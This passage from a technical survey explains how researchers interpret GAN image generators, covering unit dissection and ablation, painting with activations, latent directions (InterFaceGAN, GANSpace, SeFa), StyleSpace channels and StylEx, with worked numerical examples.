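But larger masks also overlap more by chance. If a mask covers half the picture, skin covers 40%, and their positions are unrelated, the overlap would be 20% of the picture and the union 70%, giving an IoU of 0.29. That is far above the 0.05 cut-off in *GAN Dissection*. The unit would still fail the paper's other requirement, a pixel accuracy above 0.75, because the mask and the skin region would agree on only half the pixels.

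Bau and colleagues dissected Progressive GANs trained on LSUN, a collection of photographs of rooms and buildings. In a dining room generator, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. If the unit's active region and the table region were equal in area, about half of each would overlap the other. The tables the unit matched differed in colour, shape and viewpoint. 31 of the 512 units in that layer matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 of 512 in a layer of a living room generator matched sofas.

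In the living room generator, the first convolutional layer had almost no units that matched objects, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts, while units in layers 10 and above mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

Dissection's labels agreed fairly well with people's. For 201 of the 512 units in one layer, at least half of the human descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave 154 of those units a confident label, and raters accepted 149 of these labels. Some disagreements arose because people saw too few images. They named one unit "sofa" after viewing the 20 images that activated it most, but across 1,000 images it mostly matched ceilings.

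The segmentation network introduced other errors. It had no label for the white bars at the top and bottom of some images, so dissection could not name a unit that consistently matched them. It also gave spurious labels to distorted images from an older GAN. Dissecting a face generator requires a segmentation network that has labels for eyebrows, lips and teeth, and that network could also give spurious labels to the generator's worst images.

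### Ablating and inserting units

A high IoU shows that a unit is active where tables appear, but not that it helps to draw them. Bau and colleagues therefore changed the units directly. Ablation sets a chosen group of units to zero, while insertion sets them to a high constant, their average value where the object normally appears. The average causal effect (ACE) compares how much of the concept is visible after each change:

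$$\delta_{U\to c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]}{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x)]}$$

$U$ is the group of units, and $s_c$ is 1 at pixels that show concept $c$ and 0 elsewhere. The original image is $x$, the image after insertion is $x_i$, and the image after ablation is $x_a$. If trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, 25% after insertion and 3% after ablation, the effect is (0.25 − 0.03)/0.10 = 2.2. For ablation alone, the team reported the share of the object's pixels that disappeared.

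There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test. The team instead gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 that set how far to ablate or insert it. They adjusted these numbers by gradient descent to increase the causal effect, with a penalty that kept them small, then selected the 20 units with the largest numbers.

The same kind of intervention can repair images. The team spent about ten minutes looking at the ten images that activated each unit most strongly, and flagged 20 units that were active on visible defects. Ablating them reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID; lower is better) from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. For a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means for real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. For example, means of 5 and 3 with standard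 deviations of 2 and 1 give 4 + 1 = 5.

Human raters preferred the repaired images 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for images with random units ablated. These controls make it likely that the 20 units cause the defects. However, the team measured FID on 10,000 images chosen because the flagged units were highly active in them, so the improvement on ordinary output is probably smaller. *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* (2022) proposes an automatic version of the repair for StyleGAN2 that ablates units in the early layers.

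Some objects were much harder to remove than others. In a conference room generator, ablating 20 units removed most of the pixels showing people, curtains or windows. Ablating the units for tables or chairs made the furniture smaller and sparser but rarely removed it. Bau and colleagues suggested that this is because the generator has learned that some objects are more optional than others in a given type of room. Conference rooms have chairs by definition, but they don't always have curtains. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but hard to remove from bedrooms, which nearly always have them, and this supports the explanation.

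Whether a door could be inserted depended on the surroundings. The same 20 door units produced doors of suitable size and style on churches, particularly where there was already a window, but none in the sky or on trees. The change to the feature maps grew in later layers in both cases, but grew more when the units were activated on a building. The team could not explain how the later layers suppress a door in the sky.

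In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied the same version of dissection to a classifier and to generators. The classifier, VGG-16, sorted photographs into 365 types of scene. The generators were Progressive GANs that produced images of kitchens and churches. For all the comparisons, the researchers used the same segmentation network and marked the top 1% of each unit's values.

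| | Scene classifier | Scene generator |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with most object units | the last ones | the middle ones |
| What activity on a lamp means | the unit responds to a lamp in the input | the unit helps to make a lamp in the output |
| Units removed | the 20 that most affect "ski resort" accuracy | the 20 with the highest IoU for trees |
| Result | accuracy falls from 81.4% to 53.5% (chance is 50%) | tree pixels fall by 53.3% |

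The two results aren't directly comparable, because the team chose the classifier's units by their effect and the generator's by their IoU. The generator might have lost more trees if the team had chosen its units by effect too. The two criteria can differ, as they did for one unit in the kitchen generator. Its peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, but some images had large windows even though the unit was inactive, probably because other units can produce them too.

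When the tree units were turned off, the church generator drew walls and windows where the trees had been. Bau, Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows in the final image. It could also be filling the gap with whatever usually surrounds a tree, and there is no real building behind a generated tree to check the result against.

### Units in face generators

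Both GAN dissection studies used scenes. For faces, *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) reports that 1,871 of the 6,048 channels examined in a generator trained on FFHQ affected a limited region of the image. Of these, 34.9% controlled clothes and 21% controlled hair, leaving only about 44% for all other regions. Each local channel also appeared to control a single attribute.

Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2021), in *Network Bending*, found that changing one StyleGAN2 unit doesn't normally produce anything meaningful, which they attribute to redundancy. This is compatible with the findings of *StyleSpace Analysis*, in which more than two thirds of the channels examined had no local effect, so one picked at random would usually have none. Broad and colleagues instead grouped units whose feature maps had similar spatial patterns and changed each group together.

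A few well-chosen channels can be enough to measure and change a facial feature. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) used five channels for mouth opening and five for eye opening. Photographs of different monkeys with different expressions separated along these two scales, and changing the channels moved the mouth or eyes in generated images.

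In *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Networks*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained units to match face parts instead of looking for matches afterwards. They fine-tuned a BigGAN on FFHQ and a StyleGAN on the high-resolution version of CelebA. An added loss divided the units of one 32-by-32 layer into groups and pushed the units in each group to be active at similar positions. With 24 groups, the layer's 512 units represented 11 different parts.

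The groups were tested by swapping the feature maps for the mouth, eyes or chin between two generated faces. Ten volunteers then chose, from four images, the one that the swapped part had come from. For the StyleGAN, they were right 83.6% of the time for mouths, 81.7% for chins and 63.7% for eyes. Guessing would give 25%. An earlier method, *Editing in Style* (2020), reached 37.9% for mouths and 34.6% for eyes.

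Li and colleagues also outlined parts by hand on 100 generated faces and divided the average squared change per pixel outside each outline by the average inside it. For the StyleGAN, the ratio was 0.061 for mouths and 0.050 for eyes. These ratios make the edits look more local than they may be. If a mouth covers 2% of the picture, there are 49 times as many pixels outside it as inside, so a ratio of 0.061 means that the total change outside is about three times the total inside.

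The additional loss also made the images worse. FID rose by 46% for the StyleGAN, from 12.86 to 18.81, and by 36% for the BigGAN, from 41.81 to 56.74. Li and colleagues describe the decrease in realism as slight, but it seems considerable from these figures. They also altered the generator to have part units, so we can't tell from their results how common such units are in an ordinary one.

### Can ablation remove the eyes?

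If chairs are hard to remove because every conference room has them, eyes should be hard to remove from faces, since nearly every training photograph shows them. Teeth are visible in only some photographs, so ablating teeth units should give an ordinary closed mouth. Ablating eye units should not give a face with smooth skin in place of its eyes.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, provide a partial test. They trained a DCGAN on CelebA and measured how much each of its 1,987 filters, or units, contributed to each output pixel in 32 generated faces. They calculated these contributions as Shapley values, switching units on in many random orders and averaging the change each one made.

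Shapley values address a weakness of ablating units one at a time. Suppose either of two units can darken a pupil by 1, and using both darkens it no further. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so both appear to have no effect. The Shapley value instead averages how much each unit adds when the units are switched on in random order. Each unit comes first half the time, adding 1, and second half the time, adding 0, so its Shapley value is 0.5.

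Dixit and colleagues grouped units with similar contributions and ablated whole groups. Removing a group for brown hair produced blond people, and removing a group for blond hair produced brunettes. Removing the teeth group turned an open smile into a realistic one with closed lips. Removing the eye and teeth groups together also closed the lips, but a strange dark shape appeared around the eyes.

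The result fits the main prediction, since the teeth disappeared cleanly and the eyes did not. It doesn't fit the comparison with chairs exactly, because the ablated furniture still looked like furniture, only smaller. Dixit and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a face has a natural alternative to showing teeth but none to having eyes. They also describe the network as adapting to the loss of its teeth units, but its weights did not change, so the closed lips must come from the remaining units.

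One possible mechanism is that zero is a normal value for a teeth unit but not for an eye unit. When the generator draws a closed mouth during training, its teeth units are probably near zero, so later layers learn to turn that input into lips. An eye unit would almost never be near zero at the position of an eye, so ablating it gives the later layers an input they were not trained on. Replacing the eye unit's value with its average over many faces, instead of zero, would test this. If the dark shape disappeared, the unusual value would have been its cause.

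The evidence is still limited. Dixit and colleagues showed example images without measuring how often each result occurred, and they removed the eye group only together with the teeth group. Redundancy could also explain the result for chairs. A conference room generator may have more chair units than curtain units, so removing 20 of each would leave more chairs. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could ablate growing numbers of units for eyes and for an optional item, such as glasses, and check whether plausible skin ever replaces the eyes.

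### A unit for eyes or for a place in the frame

Ablating an eye unit is only informative if it really is an eye unit. In aligned faces, a unit could earn that label by being active at the same place in every picture. Suppose its mask is always the same rectangle, 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the eye region has the same size but lies $s$ pixels to one side. The overlap is $20(40-s)$ pixels and the union is $20(40+s)$, so

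$$\text{IoU}=\frac{40-s}{40+s}$$

Shifting the mask by 5 pixels gives a score of 35/45, or 0.78, and shifting it by 30 pixels gives 10/70, or 0.14. Both exceed the cut-off of 0.05 in *GAN Dissection*, and the score drops below it only when the shift exceeds 36 pixels. The requirement for pixel accuracy doesn't rule out the shifted mask either. In a 256-by-256 image, a mask shifted by 30 pixels disagrees with the eye region on 1,200 of 65,536 pixels, so its accuracy is 98%.

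The test by Oikarinen and colleagues would not expose the problem. If the shift is 5 pixels and someone randomly deletes half of the eye labels, the expected overlap is 350 pixels and the union is 850, so the IoU falls to about 0.41. This drop is the correct response to missing labels, even though the unit has nothing to do with eyes.

Several methods for faces use this fixed layout. *Face Images as Jigsaw Puzzles* (2021) assigns parts such as the forehead, eyes and mouth to cells of an 8-by-8 grid. *PandA* (2022) describes the feature maps of all images in a set with the same spatial patterns, some of which cover the eyes, nose and mouth. The statistical model that Li and colleagues used to group units also assumes that each group's feature map is the same average picture in every image, plus noise. These methods work well if eyes stay in one place, but they can't show whether a unit is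 tied to the eyes themselves or to that position in the image.

Pairing each feature map with the eye mask of a different face is a simple control. Suppose one face has its eyes 10 pixels to the left of the usual position and another has them 10 pixels to the right. The fixed rectangle has an IoU of 30/50 = 0.60 with either mask, so swapping the masks makes no difference. A unit that follows the eyes perfectly has an IoU of 1 with the correct mask and 20/60 = 0.33 with the wrong one. Other tests change the position of the eyes, their visibility or the unit itself:

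| Test | Unit that follows eyes | Unit tied to a position |
|---|---|---|
| Swap eye masks between faces | IoU falls | IoU stays about the same |
| Generate turned or tilted heads | active area moves with the eyes | active area stays in place |
| Generate faces with dark sunglasses | response probably weakens | response stays the same |
| Copy the unit's values to a cheek | part of an eye may appear | no eye appears |

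Moving all the feature maps of an earlier layer sideways would not distinguish a true eye unit from one that only marks where eyes belong. Convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so the active areas of both units would move with the face, apart from effects near the borders. Ablation isn't decisive either, because the unit that marks the location could still be necessary for drawing the eyes, in which case removing either unit would damage them.

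*Editing in Style* avoids part of the problem by comparing activation vectors, each containing the values of all the units at one position. It clusters vectors from many images by cosine similarity, without using their positions in the image. In a 32-by-32 layer of StyleGAN, some clusters corresponded to parts such as eyes, and an annotator could name a cluster by looking at five to ten images. But a vector may contain information about position, so an eye cluster could still partly reflect where eyes usually appear.

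### Painting with activations

Copying activations to an unusual place directly tests whether they produce an eye there. In their 2020 study, Bau, Zhu and colleagues built a painting program that uses insertion. The user selects a concept, such as a dome, and brushes over part of the image. At those positions, the program switches on the 20 units with the highest IoU for that concept, or sets them to zero if the user is erasing. The later layers generate the details, so a dome painted over a steeple fits the rest of the church.

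In *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, Herdt and Maass (2024) copied the whole activation vector, rather than selected units, from one position in a hidden layer to every other position, then ran the rest of the generator. They used StyleGAN2 models of wild animal faces, churches and microscope images of tissue, as well as their own tissue generator.

Herdt and Maass call some vectors, such as those for fur, tileable because they filled the image with a natural texture. Other vectors did not tile; an eye vector, for example, produced a single long, stretched eye at the top of the picture and fur everywhere else. When Herdt and Maass copied the eye vector only to small blocks in a grid and left the original activations between them, the picture contained a grid of eyes. Blocks of two or three cells on each side worked best.

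The difference follows from how convolution works. If a layer has the same activation vector at every position, every position in later layers, except near the borders, receives the same inputs. The picture can then only repeat one small pattern, apart from the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds. That may be enough for fur, but an eye has a dark pupil next to a lighter surround, which requires different activations around it.

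To rank the vectors automatically, Herdt and Maass took one from each of 2,048 images and made a uniform and a grid picture from each vector. They compared the two pictures using features from an ImageNet classifier, only in the areas covered by the blocks. The pairs for fur were among the most similar, and those for eyes were among the least. But the ranking has no natural cut-off, so it doesn't show what proportion of vectors can be tiled.

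The grid of eyes is useful evidence on the alignment problem because it shows that a vector can produce eyes where an animal's face has none. The vector must therefore encode more than a fixed location. The grid doesn't show which units in the vector are responsible, but copying smaller and smaller groups of the vector's values would narrow this down.

Herdt and Maass also report that they could paint structures in any context using whole vectors, whereas the door units had no effect in the sky. This is probably because switching on 20 units leaves several hundred others with values for sky, while a whole vector replaces them all. But their main painting example used the tissue generator, which receives no further inputs after the painted layer. In StyleGAN2, the latent code also rescales later feature maps, so the same vector can give different results in different images. A vector copied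 from one portrait's eye to another's forehead might therefore fail to produce an eye, even if it produced one in the original portrait.

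## Directions in the latent space of face generators

Ablating units or painting with activations usually changes one part of a picture. A property such as age affects the hair, the skin and the shape of the face at once, so to change it, researchers often look for a direction, a vector they can add to the latent code to make the same person look older. They usually find this direction with a method that comes from work on classifiers.

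### From concept vectors to latent codes

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs. The user then passes both sets through a trained classifier, records the values in one hidden layer, and fits a linear boundary between the two sets of values. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped examples.

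If $f(x)$ stands for the layer's values for image $x$, and $h$ is a label's logit as a function of those values, the label's sensitivity to the concept is

$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

Suppose the "striped" direction is $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. A zebra photograph with a gradient of $(0.5,\,-0.2)$ has a sensitivity of 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step towards "striped" raises its zebra logit. A second photograph with a gradient of $(0.1,\,-0.4)$ has a sensitivity of −0.26. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity, regardless of the sensitivity's size.

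Any two sets of images, even random ones, give a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removes meaningless vectors, but it doesn't show that a vector matches its name. When the team sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes. They also tested vectors for gender and race, and took some of their concept images from Labeled Faces in the Wild.

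TCAV runs on a GAN's discriminator without changes, since the real-or-fake logit can replace a label's logit. The score for "smiling" would be the share of photographs whose "real" logit rises when their activations move slightly towards "smiling". This score would depend on how well the current generator renders smiles.

For a generator, a concept vector is a direction in the space of latent codes rather than in the space of a hidden layer's values. The researcher generates many faces, uses an attribute classifier to mark the ones that smile, and fits a boundary between the two groups of codes. Moving a code perpendicular to this boundary produces a new face. Adding a concept vector to a classifier's hidden values only changes its scores, so Kim and colleagues had to use a version of DeepDream to picture their vectors.

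A linear boundary may also suit latent codes better than a classifier's hidden values. Esser, Rombach and Ommer point out in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020) that a generator learns to make images from a simple Gaussian distribution, so straight lines between codes are meaningful. The hidden values of classifiers lack this linear structure, and earlier attribute vectors for classifiers worked only on aligned images.

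One method trains an invertible network to translate hidden values into separate factors and back. A straight path through the factors then becomes a curved path through the hidden values. In a network that compresses and reconstructs images, these curved paths produced meaningful images, while straight paths through the hidden values produced images with ghosting.

### InterFaceGAN

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, applied the boundary method to a Progressive GAN trained on the high-resolution version of CelebA. They called their method InterFaceGAN. It finds a direction in four steps:

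1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes.
2. Score each face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses with a network trained on CelebA's labels.
3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces.
4. Fit a linear boundary to the codes of 70% of these faces, and test it on the rest.

The attribute's direction is the unit vector $n$ perpendicular to the boundary. On the held-out faces, the boundaries separated the two groups with accuracies from 95.6% for eyeglasses to 100% for pose. On the 480,000 less extreme faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. Part of the drop probably comes from the attribute network, which is less reliable for ambiguous cases such as middle-aged people.

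InterFaceGAN assumes that the attribute score is proportional to $n\cdot z$, so the edit $z'=z+\alpha n$ changes the score in proportion to $\alpha$. For random codes, $n\cdot z$ follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside ±5 less than once in a million draws. Faces edited beyond this range no longer looked like the original person.

The same steps worked for image quality. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 defective images by hand, fitted a boundary, and repaired faces by moving their codes away from the defective side.

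Some of the attributes turned out to be entangled, meaning that an edit to one also changes another. The linear model predicts how much. If two scores are proportional to $n_1\cdot z$ and $n_2\cdot z$, and the entries of $z$ are independent with equal variance, the correlation between the scores equals $n_1\cdot n_2$, the cosine of the angle between the directions. The two measurements are close:

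| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |

*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, compares these correlations with those in the training photographs and finds them very similar. For example, older men in the photographs are more likely to wear glasses, and the generator reproduces this pattern.

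### Removing the shared part

To edit one attribute without the other, InterFaceGAN subtracts the part of the first direction that lies along the second:

$$n_1' = n_1-(n_1\cdot n_2)\,n_2$$

Take $n_1=(1,\,0)$ for eyeglasses and $n_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$ for age. Their product is 0.6, so a step of length 1 along $n_1$ raises the eyeglasses score by 1 and the age score by 0.6. The corrected direction is

$$(1,\,0)-0.6\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.64,\,-0.48)$$

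Its product with $n_2$ is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so the age score no longer changes. Adding this vector raises the eyeglasses score by 0.64. To raise it by 1, the code has to move 1.25, a quarter further than before and closer to the range where faces lose their identity.

The correction let Shen and colleagues make a face older without also making it more masculine, but it can only remove attributes that someone has scored. If most people with glasses in the training photographs also wear ties, the boundary for eyeglasses also separates ties from open collars, and correcting for age and gender doesn't remove ties from the eyeglasses direction. In one of the team's examples, which changed gender while holding eyeglasses and age fixed, hair blended into the background. They suggested that another direction, found with a background classifier, might help.

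The correction also leaves the generator unchanged. It affects only the path of an edit, so gender and eyeglasses still have a correlation of 0.47 in faces generated from random codes.

The attribute network is a separate source of error because its scores are used both to select the faces that define each boundary and to evaluate the edits. It was trained on CelebA, so glasses may raise its age score. Suppose they add 0.3 to the score at any given visible age. An edit that adds glasses without changing the score must then make the face look younger by 0.3. The edit would appear perfect by the network's scores, and the error would show up only if people rated the faces or if a second network, trained on photographs in which glasses and age are uncorrelated, scored them.

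Orthogonality between directions doesn't guarantee that each one changes only one attribute. In a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, Shen and colleagues found that nearly all the directions in the space of $w$, the transformed latent code, were already orthogonal, so subtracting the overlap between them changed almost nothing. But moving far along the age direction still added glasses.

Moving a code along the age direction can add glasses to a face even when the fitted directions for age and glasses are nearly orthogonal, because a generator can respond to the code nonlinearly. Suppose it draws glasses when $w_2$ is above 1, but also when $w_1$, which controls age, is above 3. Few random codes have such a high $w_1$, so nearly all the faces with glasses have a high $w_2$. The fitted direction for glasses is then close to $(0,\,1)$, which is orthogonal to the age direction $(1,\,0)$, but a long enough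 move along the age direction still raises $w_1$ above 3 and adds glasses.

The 2020 study also tested edits that changed $w$ for only some of StyleGAN's 18 layers. Moving $w$ along the gender direction raised the gender score by 0.45 when done for all the layers and by 0.44 when done for only the third and fourth. The first two layers accounted for most of the change in pose, and the last ten hardly affected any of the five attributes.

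The team used a face recognition network to measure how much edits changed a person's identity, scoring the difference between two faces from 0 to 1. In the Progressive GAN, gender edits scored 0.61, eyeglasses 0.55 and smiles 0.24. The same edits to StyleGAN's $w$ scored lower, at 0.40, 0.37 and 0.21. The recognition network may be biased, since glasses make the same person harder to recognise.

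### Directions without labels

InterFaceGAN can find only attributes chosen in advance. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses principal component analysis (PCA) to look for directions without needing labels. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

PCA can't be applied usefully to the original latent code, which varies equally in every direction. For StyleGAN2, Härkönen and colleagues therefore drew a million random codes, converted them to $w$, and ran PCA on the results. This took about two minutes. For an edit, $V$ holds the components as columns and $x$ contains the user's slider settings:

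$$w'=w+Vx$$

In a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, the first 100 of the 512 principal components accounted for 85% of the variance in $w$. The first component mostly changed apparent gender, while the second changed both apparent gender and head rotation. Applying the second component to only the first three layers rotated the head with much less change to other features. The eleventh component, applied to layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), changed hair colour. The user still has to look through the components, choose the layers and name the results.

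None of these components moved the face across the frame, which Härkönen and colleagues attribute to the careful alignment of faces in FFHQ. A generator trained on the original LFW images would probably have components for position and scale, which might rank above those for expression. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, a 2025 survey, lists more varied images as a benefit of GANSpace, but a component can only produce variation that the generator has already learned.

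An edit's effect also depends on the starting face. A "wrinkles" direction aged adults but had no significant effect on a child, and a lipstick direction had little or no effect on men. Moving far in the masculine direction seemed to put the person in front of a microphone. Härkönen and colleagues attribute such results to the training photographs. The microphone could easily go unnoticed in a test that scored only facial attributes.

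Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, proposed SeFa, which needs neither labels nor sampled codes. A generator's first operation on a code is usually $y=Az+b$, where $A$ is a matrix of trained weights. Adding $\alpha n$ to the code therefore adds $\alpha An$ to $y$, whatever the starting face. SeFa looks for the unit vectors that cause the largest change:

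$$n^*=\arg\max_{\lVert n\rVert=1}\lVert An\rVert^2$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^{\mathsf T}A$ with the largest eigenvalues. For example,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{\mathsf T}A=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 9 and 1. A step of length 1 along $(0.71,\,0.71)$ changes $y$ by 3, while a step of the same length along $(0.71,\,-0.71)$ changes it by 1, so SeFa ranks the first direction higher. In StyleGAN, $A$ contains the weights that convert $w$ into settings for the chosen layers. The calculation takes less than a second.

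As *OptGAN* (2022) explains, SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, while GANSpace is PCA on the codes. The two methods can therefore rank directions differently. If $w_1$ varies three times as much as $w_2$ but the generator multiplies $w_1$ by weights a tenth as large, GANSpace ranks $w_1$ first and SeFa ranks $w_2$ first. Neither method measures how much the generated image changes.

Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on a Progressive GAN trained on the high-resolution version of CelebA. They edited 2,000 faces along each direction and recorded the average change in the scores from an attribute network, again trained on CelebA:

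| Method and direction | Gender score | Age score | Eyeglasses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN, gender | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN, age | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN, eyeglasses | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| SeFa, gender | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| SeFa, age | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| SeFa, eyeglasses | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

InterFaceGAN's uncorrected eyeglasses direction changed the gender score more than the eyeglasses score. SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses, and the gender and eyeglasses rows in its table are identical. According to the paper's text, age and eyeglasses share a direction, which doesn't match the table. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are not a large enough variation to satisfy SeFa's objective. A method that ranks directions by the size of the variation they produce will tend to miss small or rare features, even ones that people notice immediately.

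SeFa did better than GANSpace on a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ. The attribute scores changed by 0.38 with SeFa and 0.33 with GANSpace, and people judged that SeFa changed the intended attribute better in 59% of comparisons. SeFa also found directions for hairstyles, which don't fit a yes-or-no label.

### Single style channels

The directions these methods find usually change many of the generator's units together. *StyleSpace Analysis* examined, one at a time, the numbers that control StyleGAN2's units. Each layer converts $w$ into a list of style parameters, one per unit, that rescale the units' effects. A 1024-by-1024 generator has 9,088 of these parameters, called style channels, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 affect only how the generator converts feature maps into colours.

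The team compared the style channels with $z$ and $w$ using 500,000 generated faces and attribute classifiers trained on CelebA. They trained models to predict 31 attributes from each kind of code, using only the faces that scored in the top and bottom 2% for each attribute. Disentanglement is high if each number in the code relates to at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute relates to at most one number. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

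| Code | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| $w$ | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The codes $w$ and the style channels give almost the same accuracy, so they contain nearly the same information about the attributes. They differ in how many numbers that information is spread across.

To find channels with local effects, the team calculated how the image changed with each channel. For each channel, this gives one column of a Jacobian, which they reshaped into an image. They compared the brightest part of this image with regions such as the hair or mouth, and kept the channel if the same region matched best in most of 1,000 faces. But in aligned photographs, a channel that always changes the same area of the frame could also pass this test.

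They used a different calculation to find channels for a named attribute, such as grey hair. For each example face with grey hair, they measured how many standard deviations each channel was from its average over all generated faces. A channel's relevance is the average of these differences divided by their spread. A channel with an average difference of 2 standard deviations scores 4 if the spread is 0.5, but 1 if the spread is 2. The method therefore favours channels that differ from their usual value by a similar amount in every example.

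The team used 1,000 examples for each of 26 attributes and checked the 30 highest-ranked channels by eye. They found single-channel controls for 16 attributes, including gender, black hair and grey hair, which each had one controlling channel. They found none for the other ten, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". "Young" probably depends on several visible features, so no single channel could control all of them.

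Far fewer examples may be enough. In a test on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, a correct channel ranked among the top five more than 92% of the time with 20 examples, when the search was restricted to channels that act on the relevant part of the face.

The team also edited faces by the same amount with each method and measured how much other attributes changed. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, editing a single channel changed other attributes less than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN did. With GANSpace, adding lipstick also lightened the face, and adding grey hair made it look older. The comparison again relied on classifiers trained on CelebA, so it couldn't detect changes in attributes those classifiers didn't cover.

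StyleGAN is probably easier to interpret than earlier generators, without producing worse images. Finding a style channel takes less work than dissecting and ablating units. StyleGAN also has separate inputs for styles and random noise, which may help separate the properties people care about from incidental detail. But it generally works on narrow collections, such as faces or churches, and there are far fewer possible faces than possible photographs of ImageNet objects.

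Some figures in *StyleSpace Analysis* are consistent with this limit. Local channels made up 30.9% of the feature-map channels in the face generator, 15.3% in one for cars and 7.8% in one for bedrooms. Bedrooms vary more in layout than aligned portraits. However, the bedroom generator also produced much smaller images, so the type of picture may not explain the whole difference.

### Whether a direction is unique or causal

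Many vectors can increase the same attribute. If the smile score equals $z_1$, then $(1,\,0)$ raises it fastest, but $(0.6,\,0.8)$ also raises it while changing whatever $z_2$ controls. Boundary methods use the vector perpendicular to the decision boundary, PCA ranks directions by variance, and SeFa ranks them by how strongly the generator's weights amplify them, so the three may give different vectors.

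In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) replaced GANSpace's PCA with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components. They report better and less entangled edits. But Härkönen and colleagues had already found that the principal components of $w$ were nearly independent. If a distribution is close to Gaussian and each component is rescaled to the same variance, many other sets of directions are nearly independent too. Independence alone therefore can't identify the directions that match visible properties.

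Moving a code along a direction is an experiment on the generator, so it gives better causal evidence than a correlation between codes and labels. If adding a vector makes 2,000 faces smile, the vector causes smiles in those faces. But this doesn't show that the generator uses the vector as a separate control, or that it has no other way to produce a smile. Härkönen and colleagues found that several components could often produce similar effects.

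Checking whether a direction is named correctly is harder than measuring its effect. A vector called "age" might whiten the hair without changing the skin, and a classifier could still estimate a higher age for the edited faces. Holding the hair fixed while moving along the direction would show whether anything else contributes to the score. The results for children and lipstick also mean that the test needs a wide range of starting faces, since an average over adults can hide a failure on children.

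### Using a generator to explain a classifier

The same controls can help explain a classifier. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which trains a StyleGAN for this purpose because an ordinary GAN may not learn the details that a particular classifier uses. For example, if a classifier detects a disease from a subtle sign that the generator never produces, no direction in the generator can show that sign.

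StylEx therefore adds the classifier to the training. The generator receives the classifier's intended output as an extra input, and an encoder converts real images into codes that the generator turns back into images. If $x$ is the original image, $x'$ its reconstruction and $C$ the classifier, one part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{cls}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[C(x')\,\Vert\,C(x)\big]$$

The classifier part of the loss is zero when the classifier gives the same probabilities for the original image and its reconstruction. If the classifier gives 80% and 20% for the original but 60% and 40% for the reconstruction, this part is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.8)+0.4\ln(0.4/0.2)\approx0.10$. Other parts of the loss keep the reconstruction similar to the original. Researchers can then change single style channels and see which ones alter the classifier's decision. Unlike a heatmap, the edited image can show what changed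 within a region.

Training a StyleGAN with a classifier loss makes its style channels more relevant to the classifier but less representative of an ordinary StyleGAN. The generator could also reduce this loss by adding faint patterns that the classifier detects but people can't see. The visible change in an edited face might then have little to do with the change in the classifier's score. To test this, researchers could make the same visible change by hand in a real photograph and check whether the classifier's score changes in the same way.

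### Comparing two face generators

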